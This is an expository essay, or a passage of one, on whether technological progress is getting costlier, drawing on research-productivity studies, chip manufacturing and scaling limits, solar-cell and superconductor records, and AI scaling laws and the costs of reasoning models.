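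Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial fell from more than eight to just over one. Research productivity for all cancers rose until the mid-1980s and then declined. Over the whole period from 1975 to 2006, it fell 4.8-fold per clinical trial but only 1.2-fold per publication of any kind. For heart disease, it fell 25-fold per trial and 5-fold per publication between 1968 and 2011.

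Research effort on new drugs rose 9-fold after 1970, while the number of drugs approved per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007. Approvals then picked up, and by 2014 the number per unit of effort was 5 times lower than in 1970. However, these counts give minor and major drugs equal weight.

Research productivity also fell in the US economy as a whole, by a factor of 41. Bloom and colleagues use the economy-wide figures to answer the objection that each line of research becomes less productive while new lines keep starting, as in a succession of S-curves. Growth from new lines should also appear in those figures. Nearly all of the drop came from the rise in research effort, and slower growth accounted for less than a factor of two.

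Clancy's OECD essay, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, found considerable agreement that constant research effort has not produced constant proportional gains. People disagree mainly about the cause and about whether proportional gains are the right measure.

### Researchers who know more about less

One possible cause is that new researchers have more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones reasoned that as knowledge accumulates, each generation must study longer to reach the frontier or specialise more narrowly. Narrower specialists can do less alone and have to work in teams.

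Jones's data on inventors fit this account. Over time, inventors became older at their first invention, more specialised, and more likely to work in teams. Jones also found, to his surprise, that specialisation and teamwork were greater in fields with a deeper body of knowledge, but that age at first invention hardly differed between fields (quoted in Klein, 2009, *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge*). Inventors in the deepest fields seem to have coped by narrowing their expertise more than by studying longer.

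Jones's evidence supports the idea that progress needs increasingly specialised people. This is a kind of narrowing, but it concerns how technologies are produced, and it does not imply that they need increasingly special conditions of use.

*Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, cites a 2019 finding that small teams tend to disrupt existing ideas while large teams tend to develop them. If that is right, a shift to large teams would make research more incremental.

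Researchers disagree about whether research has become less disruptive. The usual measure gives a patent or paper a high score if later work cites it without citing the earlier work it built on. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of studies, includes Funk and Owen-Smith's 2017 analysis of 2.9 million US patents, which found that the average patent became less disruptive between 1977 and 2005. But a work with no recorded references gets the top score once anyone cites it, so gaps in old records could create a false decline.

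*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) defends the finding against this objection and lists studies that used other methods. One of them, by Copara and colleagues, tracked medical concepts through 33 million papers and also found a decline, though only from 2014 to 2021. Agreement between different methods is better evidence than many studies that use the same index, because those would all share its faults. The direction of the trend now looks more certain than its size.

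Measured by simple counts of output, however, research productivity has risen. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports that the number of papers per researcher worldwide roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five ways to measure research productivity and notes that they do not rise and fall together.

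### Are ideas really getting harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so any obstacle that keeps an idea from affecting growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's essay *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of better seeds that farmers don't buy because they haven't heard of them or think they're risky. Yields would stall even though researchers had found a way to raise them.

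In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) therefore asked separately how much research it takes to produce an idea and how much growth follows from each idea. They used patents as their measure of ideas and matched them to census records covering all US private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021.

Patents per dollar of inflation-adjusted research spending rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Patents vary greatly in importance, so Fort and colleagues also counted citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Both measures also ended higher per dollar than they began, although breakthroughs rose sharply with personal computers and the internet and then fell back.

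They then examined how a given firm's patenting changed as its research increased. Doubling a firm's accumulated research spending was associated with about 20 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 39 percent more in 2012 to 2016. Within a firm, returns to research therefore diminish steeply at any one time, but the decline has become less steep over the decades.

Fort and colleagues disagree with Bloom and colleagues partly because the two studies chose different firms. Bloom and colleagues took their firm-level evidence from companies listed on the stock market, and among those companies Fort and colleagues also found that patents per research dollar ended the period lower than they began. But listed companies' share of US patents fell from 63 to 55 percent over the period. The share from manufacturers, the focus of many older studies, fell from more than 70 percent to about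 30 percent.

A larger part comes from what counts as an equal step. Suppose a field has 1,000 patents and 100 researchers who each add one patent a year, so the stock of ideas grows by 10 percent a year. Once the stock reaches 10,000 patents, 10 percent growth takes 1,000 new patents a year. If each researcher now produces 1.5 patents a year, the field needs 667 researchers. Patents per researcher can therefore rise by half while research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, falls by 85 percent in the same field.

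Fort and colleagues' results imply that more research brings more patents, but they note that this does not guarantee faster growth in the stock of patents. Although they report that the total US stock grew faster over the period, research spending roughly tripled. The stock's growth rate would also have had to roughly triple to keep research productivity, as Bloom and colleagues define it, constant.

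Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and changes in patent law or business strategy can alter how many patents a given amount of research yields. But Fort and colleagues found that the link between patents and growth has strengthened, whereas it should have weakened if patents had simply become more trivial. In the late 1970s, an extra 10 percentage points of patent growth went with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker over five years. By 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. This is a correlation, and successful firms may simply patent more, but it is evidence against the idea that patents have lost their value.

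If ideas still come at the old rate and still help the firms that have them, something else must explain why growth has not sped up. The Asterisk essay attributes this to markets, citing evidence that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones. It leaves the reason for this shift open, suggesting market power, regulation and finance as possible causes.

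*The rising returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) offers another explanation. It found that in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, the return on research rose sharply, but so did the rate at which rivals' research made a firm's own research obsolete. A firm might therefore find improvements more easily but lose the benefit of each one sooner. Each improvement would then cost less while a lasting lead would cost more, so claim A would hold only for the lasting lead.

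EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* explains why this dispute matters for AI. If growth is slow because each researcher achieves less, many AI researchers could make up the difference. But if it is slow because of how firms compete and adopt new technology, extra researchers of any kind would help much less.

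## Conditions for makers and for users of chips, solar cells and superconductors

Individual engineering cases can test claim B (narrowing), unlike patent counts and product catalogues. Chips, solar cells and superconductors have all improved for decades, but they differ in whether the maker or the user must provide the special conditions.

### What a leading chip factory needs

Chip makers print circuits with light. A machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on a silicon disc, called a wafer, and chemicals then etch the pattern into the surface. Shorter wavelengths allow finer patterns. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), or 13.5 millionths of a millimetre. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, produces this light from molten tin. A generator shoots out 50,000 tiny droplets a second, each travelling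 at 70 metres per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off the light.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the optics consist of mirrors in a vacuum. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, each mirror has over 100 layers and is smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. ZEISS, which makes the optics, reports that a complete system weighs about 3.5 tons and has more than 35,000 parts. The machines stand in clean rooms, where filters remove dust from the air because a single speck can ruin a circuit.

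Names such as "3 nm" and "2 nm" now label chip generations and don't give the size of any part. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* lists a resolution of 13 nm for the machines that print both generations.

In 2017, a factory for the next generation of chips cost about $7 billion, according to an industry estimate in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* reports a consultancy's estimate of $28 billion for a 2 nm factory, $8 billion more than for a 3 nm one. The law and economics centre ICLE puts the price of the newest type of EUV machine at more than $400 million.

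Few companies can afford a leading-edge chip factory. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* counts 25 manufacturers with one in 2002–2003 and only four by 2014–2016, one of which then gave up on newer generations. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* names three companies with 2 nm processes: TSMC, Intel and Samsung.

The same paper projected that, if trends continued, the market would support only one leading-edge manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. Factory and development costs had been rising by 13 percent a year while chip sales grew by 5 percent, so it predicted that manufacturers would slow down. AI has since made the market much larger. TechInsights reports that sales of chips made to order grew by 22 percent in 2025 and projects 29 percent growth for 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC now builds or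 converts nine factory phases a year, up from an average of four. Rising costs have reduced the number of manufacturers but have not yet stopped progress.

Estimates differ on whether each transistor still gets cheaper. *Defying Moore*, a study of chip economics, estimates that a 3 nm wafer costs 2.6 times as much as a 12 nm one, but that each transistor on it costs half as much. The step from 5 nm to 3 nm saved only 4 percent. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* uses a consultancy's figures, in which the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and then rose. On either estimate, the rapid fall in cost has ended, which supports claim A (rising cost).

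The user of a chip needs none of this equipment. Although the conditions for making chips have become far narrower, people can use them in a far wider range of conditions. In 1946, the ENIAC computer filled a large room, and its operators had to rewire it by hand to change the calculation. Samsung's first 2 nm chip, the Exynos 2600, runs on battery power in a pocket-sized phone and can switch between thousands of programs.

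### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Raising one measure of chip performance, clock speed, did create difficulties for users. Clock speed is the number of steps a processor takes per second. *Energy Efficiency trends in HPC* (2025) describes how it rose steadily until around 2004, because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip hotter.

The engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why in 1974. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to:

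C × V² × f

C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to reach a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. The table shows the effect of shrinking every length on the chip by 30 percent, which fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Each figure is the new value divided by the old one.

| Case | Capacitance | Voltage | Clock speed | Power per transistor | Heat per unit of area |
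|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rule | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Voltage stays the same | 0.7 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Voltage and clock speed stay the same | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Dennard's rule worked for about thirty years. Then voltages became so low that transistors no longer switched off completely, and leaking current wasted power. Engineers could not lower the voltage much further, so each increase in clock speed made chips hotter. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), clock speeds stalled near 4 gigahertz, or 4 billion steps a second. Chips can still run faster in short bursts. Hobbyists have passed 9 gigahertz under specialised conditions, by cooling a processor with liquid helium.

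The last row of the table shows that extra transistors add heat even at a constant clock speed. In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) estimated that a large 5 nm chip limited to 800 watts could deliver only about 30 percent of the performance its transistors would otherwise allow.

### Many cores and Amdahl's law

With clock speeds stuck, designers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. A second core helps only if the work can be divided. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the overall gain when only part of a task gets faster. Lu (2026), in *Modernizing Amdahl's Law*, states it as:

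speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

P is the share of the original running time that is sped up, and N is the number of cores or, more generally, how many times faster that share runs.

Suppose a task takes 100 minutes, and a new chip does the work that filled 90 of those minutes 100 times faster. That work now takes 0.9 minutes, but the other 10 minutes remain. The whole task takes 10.9 minutes, so it is only about 9 times faster.

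| Share of the task that benefits | 10 times faster on that share | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

Speeding up slightly more of a task can help as much as a tenfold increase in a chip's peak speed. A chip that is 10 times faster on 99 percent of the task finishes in the same time as one that is 100 times faster on 90 percent.

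Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same, whereas Gustafson's law, which Lu presents alongside it, assumes that people use a faster machine for bigger tasks. Suppose a weather office runs each forecast for an hour on the new chip, with 6 minutes spent on the part that hasn't sped up and 54 on the part that has. The old chip would have needed 6 minutes plus 90 hours, so the speed-up is about 90. The part that hasn't sped up therefore matters less when users want a bigger result in the same time than when they want the same result sooner.

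### Special-purpose chips

Designers also turned to chips that do fewer kinds of task but do them better. The most common is the graphics processor, or GPU, which now does much of the world's AI computing. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* compares a typical GPU with a typical general-purpose processor, or CPU. The GPU has about a third of the CPU's clock speed but can do about 100 times as many calculations in each step. Data from the nearest memory also takes at least six times as many steps to reach it. The GPU is therefore much faster when many similar calculations can run side by side, but slower when each step depends on the last.

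Until about 2005, a faster clock sped up almost every program. Since then, the largest gains have been in programs that are parallel, predictable, light on memory access and tolerant of rounding. This shift fits claim B.

The slowdown in CPUs also made special-purpose chips a better investment. A chip that is twice as fast as a CPU loses its lead in less than two years if CPUs improve by 48 percent a year, as they did at their peak. At 8 percent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the lead lasts nine years. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* calculates how many special-purpose chips a buyer would need to justify the cost of designing them:

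| Advantage over a CPU | Chips needed if CPUs improve 48% a year | Chips needed if CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| Twice as fast | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The move to special-purpose designs was partly an economic choice. They had always been faster at their own tasks, but they became worth buying only once general-purpose designs stopped improving so quickly.

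### How far specialisation can go

Fuchs and Wentzlaff tried to measure how much of the improvement in chips came from better design rather than better transistors. From data sheets for about 2,600 processors, they estimated how much faster a chip should be because of its transistors alone, then divided its actual improvement by that estimate. Chips for mining Bitcoin, which repeat one fixed calculation, became 510 times faster per unit of chip area within about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, which left a factor of only 1.7 for better design. The fastest video-decoding chip in their sample was 64 times as fast as the slowest, but it used its transistors no better.

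According to a summary written for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, designers run out of improvements soonest on the tasks that best suit specialised hardware, which are fixed, highly parallel and well understood. When the summary was written, design was still bringing gains in deep learning, the kind of AI that uses large neural networks.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also projected how much faster such chips could become before transistors stopped improving. They estimated further gains of 1.4 to 2.5 times for graphics, 2 to 20 times for Bitcoin mining and 3 to 130 times for video decoding. Some of these ranges are too wide to be of much use. The estimates are also out of date, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff assumed that 5 nm would be the last generation, and 2 nm chips are now on sale. Their division of past gains doesn't depend on that assumption.

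*Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization* (Yu and Wentzlaff, 2026) models eight chip generations after 3 nm. To keep improving performance at the old pace, chips would need at least 78 times the area and cost at least 117 times as much to make. Yu and Wentzlaff recommend somewhat less specialised chips that users can reconfigure for several tasks, because these would save area. If designers follow this advice, the next chips to perform better will also have a wider range of uses.

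*Defying Moore* finds more room for better design in AI chips, partly because better transistors help less than people expect. It models a chip that moves from 12 nm to 3 nm transistors and runs a language model. Calculation takes up 64 percent of the time and becomes 14.5 times faster. Another 26 percent depends on how fast data moves to and from memory, and doesn't speed up at all. The last 10 percent consists of waiting for other delays and becomes perhaps 2.6 times faster. By Amdahl's law:

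speed-up = 1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9

The usual reading of Moore's law would suggest an eightfold speed-up. In simulations, a more specialised design with 12 nm transistors beat two widely used Nvidia GPUs with smaller transistors (7 nm and 5 nm). Simulations leave out many problems of real products, but the result suggests that AI chips had not yet reached the limit that Bitcoin chips had reached.

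Lu argues that AI chips are nevertheless becoming more flexible. In his model, a designer divides a chip between fixed circuits for settled tasks and programmable circuits for work that keeps changing and benefits from more computing. If such work makes up 90 percent of the total, fixed circuits are worth including only if they are more than 10 times as efficient as programmable ones, and at 95 percent, more than 20 times. Google's AI chips, for example, are built to speed up a type of arithmetic that many models use, rather than to run any one model.

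A narrow range of calculations can also support a wide range of uses. The same AI model can translate, write programs and answer questions, all with similar arithmetic. Phones avoid much of the limitation of special-purpose circuits by combining several of them with general-purpose cores. Users may therefore never notice that each special-purpose circuit does only a narrow range of calculations.

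### Solar cells in the laboratory and on the roof

A solar cell's efficiency is the share of sunlight's energy it turns into electricity. Laboratories often set records with tiny cells, while customers buy modules, which are panels of many connected cells. Large devices are usually less efficient because the current has further to travel, uniform coatings are harder to make, and the edges and the gaps between cells produce no power.

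pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) summarises the latest edition of the standard record tables, which a group led by Martin Green at the University of New South Wales compiles twice a year. Perovskites, in the second row, are a newer class of light-absorbing crystal. The third row combines both materials in a tandem cell, in which each layer absorbs a different part of the spectrum.

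| Material | Record cell | Best large module | Module efficiency ÷ cell efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% (140 cm²) | 26.4% (1.9 m²) | 0.94 |
| Perovskite | 28.0% (0.05 cm²) | 19.3% (0.72 m²) | 0.69 |
| Perovskite and silicon | 35.2% (1 cm²) | 29.4% (1.7 m²) | 0.84 |

The perovskite record comes from a cell smaller than a grain of rice, the smallest size allowed in the tables. Silicon, the oldest of these technologies, loses the least efficiency between cell and module, which suggests that the loss shrinks as a technology matures. The tandem module is stronger evidence against narrowing conditions, because at full size it is more efficient than the best silicon cell made in any laboratory. But it still has to last for decades outdoors, and perovskites tend to break down in heat and moisture.

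The efficiency gap between record laboratory cells and the modules on sale has also narrowed. In the mid-2010s, typical silicon modules were about 16 percent efficient, while the record silicon cell reached 25.6 percent, 1.6 times as high. Modules on sale now reach about 22 or 23 percent, and the record is only about 1.25 times as high. This counts against claim C (widening gap).

This is partly because the record is already close to the physical limit, which is about 29.4 percent for a plain silicon cell. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2024) gives a record of 27.3 percent, 0.8 percentage points higher than two years earlier. Manufacturers started further below the limit, so they could improve faster.

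The most efficient solar cells need narrower conditions. In 2022, the Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems in Germany reached 47.6 percent with a four-layer cell under sunlight concentrated 665 times. Lenses and mirrors can concentrate only direct sunlight, so such a cell needs clear skies and a mount that follows the sun. The best module under unconcentrated light reaches 34.4 percent, but its area is only 0.08 m².

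### Superconductors under pressure

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below its critical temperature. This temperature is both the measure of performance and an operating condition, because a material with a higher critical temperature works over a wider range of temperatures. Physicists use the kelvin scale (K), which starts at absolute zero. Room temperature is about 295 K.

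The history in the table comes mainly from *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | Ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium-germanium film | 23 K | Ordinary |
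| 1987 | Yttrium-based copper oxide | 93 K | Ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 133 K | Ordinary |
| 1994 | The same mercury-based oxide | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 K | 180–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | 298 K | 260 GPa |
| 2026 | The mercury-based oxide, after pressure treatment | 151 K | Ordinary |

Until 1993, progress made superconductors easier to use. Mercury needs expensive liquid helium, but a material discovered in 1987 works in liquid nitrogen, a cheap industrial coolant that boils at 77 K. After 1993, the record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure did not rise for more than 30 years, while the record under pressure rose by 134 K.

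*Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a superconductor that needs no cooling. The researchers squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy and a hydrogen-rich compound between two diamonds and heated them with a laser. In some samples, resistance fell to zero, and a magnetic field lowered the critical temperature, as it should in a superconductor. The samples were only 10 to 20 thousandths of a millimetre across, too small for the researchers to test whether they also expelled magnetic fields, another defining property. The material began to break down below about 195 GPa, nearly two million times atmospheric pressure, so a user would need to keep it in a diamond press.

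朱 (2026) reports in *镍氧化物超导转变温度突破100 K* that the record transition temperature of nickel-based superconductors similarly rose from about 80 K in 2023 to 100.5 K in 2026, again under high pressure.

Deng and colleagues found a way to apply the pressure during production instead of during use. They squeezed the mercury-based oxide to raise its critical temperature, cooled it to 4.2 K and then quickly released the pressure. The material kept most of the improvement. One sample had a critical temperature of 158 K at 18.9 GPa and 151 K afterwards at ordinary pressure, 18 K above the previous record for that pressure.

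One sample of the treated material kept its improved state for at least three days at 77 K, but when the researchers warmed another to room temperature, its critical temperature fell from 147 K to 143 K. A user would therefore have to keep the material cold even when it was not in use. The samples were also only about a tenth of a millimetre across. Still, the gap between the record critical temperatures with and without pressure, which had grown from 31 K in 1994 to 165 K in 2025, shrank to 147 K.

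A higher critical temperature doesn't guarantee wider use. Most hospital MRI scanners still use niobium-titanium because manufacturers can easily draw it into long, strong wires, even though it needs liquid helium. Yttrium barium copper oxide, discovered in 1987, has a critical temperature about ten times as high, but it is brittle.

### Which cases fit claim B

Superconductors fit claim B from 1994 to 2025, when every new record required high pressure, but not before 1994, when higher critical temperatures made them easier to use. The 2026 result partly contradicts the claim. Solar cells under concentrated light fit it, but solar modules do not, since full-size panels now outperform the best silicon cells from the laboratory. Chips fit in two ways. The conditions for making them have narrowed more than any others discussed here, although general-purpose chips became usable almost anywhere.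 For users, the claim holds for special-purpose chips, whose gains depend on the kind of work they are given.

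## Experiments on how AI performance responds to computing power

Records of chips and crops show what past gains cost, but nobody can rerun that history with a different research budget. AI researchers can come close by training a series of models with different amounts of compute and measuring how much each increase improves performance. This tests claim A (rising cost) directly, with compute as the input.

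### How a scaling experiment works

Most scaling experiments measure how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score the model, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then average the results over the passage (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). This average is called the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10 percent would have a loss of 2.30. At 50 percent, its loss would be 0.69.

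Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared three designs: a modern transformer (the type of network behind nearly all current language models), a transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM, the type that transformers replaced. They trained each design at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million weights to between 20 and 29 million. They adjusted the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, for each size because a badly tuned large model would make extra compute look less useful than it is.

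They then plotted loss against compute and kept only the lowest loss for each amount of compute. They subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no amount of compute could remove, from each of these values and fitted a power law to the remainders.

### The fitted law and its arithmetic

Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the standard form of the law:

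L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to their results. E is the floor. It is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Training takes about 6 × N × D calculations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. With the best split, the law depends on compute alone:

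L = E + K × C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

C is compute and K is another constant. The second term is the reducible loss, and halving it takes 2^(1/κ) times as much compute.

Two papers made these laws famous. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute and recommended using most extra compute for larger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later researchers traced the 2020 result to small models, an incomplete count of the weights and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The 2020 advice on model size was dropped, though the power law held up.

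| Exponent (κ) | Source | Fall in reducible loss from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The 2020 paper | 11% | about 1,050,000 times |
| 0.063 | Lu's example | 14% | about 60,000 times |
| 0.093 | Gundlach and colleagues | 19% | about 1,700 times |
| 0.154 | The 2022 paper | 30% | about 90 times |

With an exponent of 0.05, halving the reducible loss requires doubling compute 20 times, about a million-fold increase. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years, compared with 4.6 years for an exponent of 0.093.

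These exponents are not strictly comparable, because the experiments used different text and divided it into tokens differently, and the law in the 2020 paper has no floor. Still, returns to compute diminish in every row, though estimates of how severely they diminish differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

### Ord's argument about logarithmic charts

In January 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the usual charts hide how poor these returns are. The 2020 paper's chart plots loss against compute on logarithmic axes that cover very different ranges, so the straight line down from one corner to the other looks like steady progress. Reducing the loss from 6 to 3 takes a million times as much compute.

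If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute needed grows with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists usually consider a method practical if the compute it needs grows with the second or third power of the size of the problem. Ord also points out that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each model was clearly better than the last, but in most fields people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources.

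Ord accepts that the expense may be worthwhile. The financial value of a model could rise much faster than its loss falls, and when the scaling race began, companies could still afford to increase compute thousands of times over. His argument therefore concerns how much progress costs and does not imply that it will stop. *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, a short essay, proposes using “diminishing returns” only for results worse than the known power law predicts. A model that cost 70 times as much and performed exactly as the power law predicts would show diminishing returns under the definition used for claim A, but not under the essay’s.

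### Models that reason longer before answering

Ord makes the same argument about reasoning models. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. In both charts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with compute plotted on a logarithmic scale.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks AI trends, sets out Ord's figures. Using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the score from about 20 to about 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards good outputs, raised it only from about 33 to about 66 percent. With about half the gain for each 100-fold increase, raising the score from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement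 learning.

Suppose an answer at the 20 percent level costs one cent and one at the 50 percent level costs 10 cents. If performance rises in a straight line against the logarithm of cost, an answer at the 80 percent level costs a dollar. The first 30-point gain adds 9 cents per answer, and the second adds 90. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord therefore expects the move to reasoning models to impose a lasting cost.

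Epoch AI thinks both parts of this argument may be overstated. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, so any slope read from them is rough. In a separate study of reinforcement learning, a better method gave more than twice the slope of a standard one, though the study used far less compute than o1 did.

The cost per answer also falls quickly once a model has reached a given level of performance. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third in eight months.

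Ord largely describes what the first users of a new ability pay, while Epoch AI largely describes the much lower price two years later. Epoch AI concedes that part of this saving may not be real, because small models trained to imitate large ones score higher on benchmarks than their general ability warrants.

### Why loss is a poor measure of usefulness

The strongest objection to Ord's arithmetic is that people do not pay for a lower loss in itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released the losses of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

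The geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct next token was 37 percent for GPT-3.5, 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the mathematics model. A seemingly small difference in loss therefore separates a 2022 chatbot from a system that solves open problems. Better post-training accounts for some of the difference in ability, which is another reason not to judge a model by its loss.

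Pachocki proposed basing safety limits on the measure. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

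Loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures behind this objection, including scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Loss after pre-training | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

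GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but scored below both reasoning models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

Kaplan's other two objections are that companies under a limit could shift the figure by changing the training recipe or the test format, and that they could put more effort into reinforcement learning. He warned that reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Because each company tests on its own private code, outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels.

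AI progress looks different depending on which of these measures is used. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released nearly three years apart, except for a dip with the larger GPT-4.5. Measured by loss, progress seems to have plateaued. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its own index, which combines many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models.

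Pretraining loss then began to fall faster too. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than the compute behind each model, so it does not refute diminishing returns to compute. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against compute, which a test of claim A needs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to enlarge its pre-training runs, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing capacity almost at once. Ord suspects that the sudden bend is an artefact of measurement. *Don't Worry About the Vase* doubts this but notes that the test sample is small.

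### The falling cost of a given score

The cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance, rather than the newest level, has fallen sharply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. This cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

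At 13-fold a year, a million-fold saving takes about five and a half years. Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running a model as good as an earlier one, whereas the million-fold increase in Ord's example is in the compute needed to train a better model, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The 13-fold rate is also an average over scores that were first reached at different times. For any one score, the cost falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year after two years. If the rate slowed steadily over those two years and then stayed at 4.7, a million-fold saving would take about seven years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up, so some of the early fall may come from shrinking profit margins. A reader commented under their article that investors are covering losses at AI companies, so prices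 may be below the true cost.

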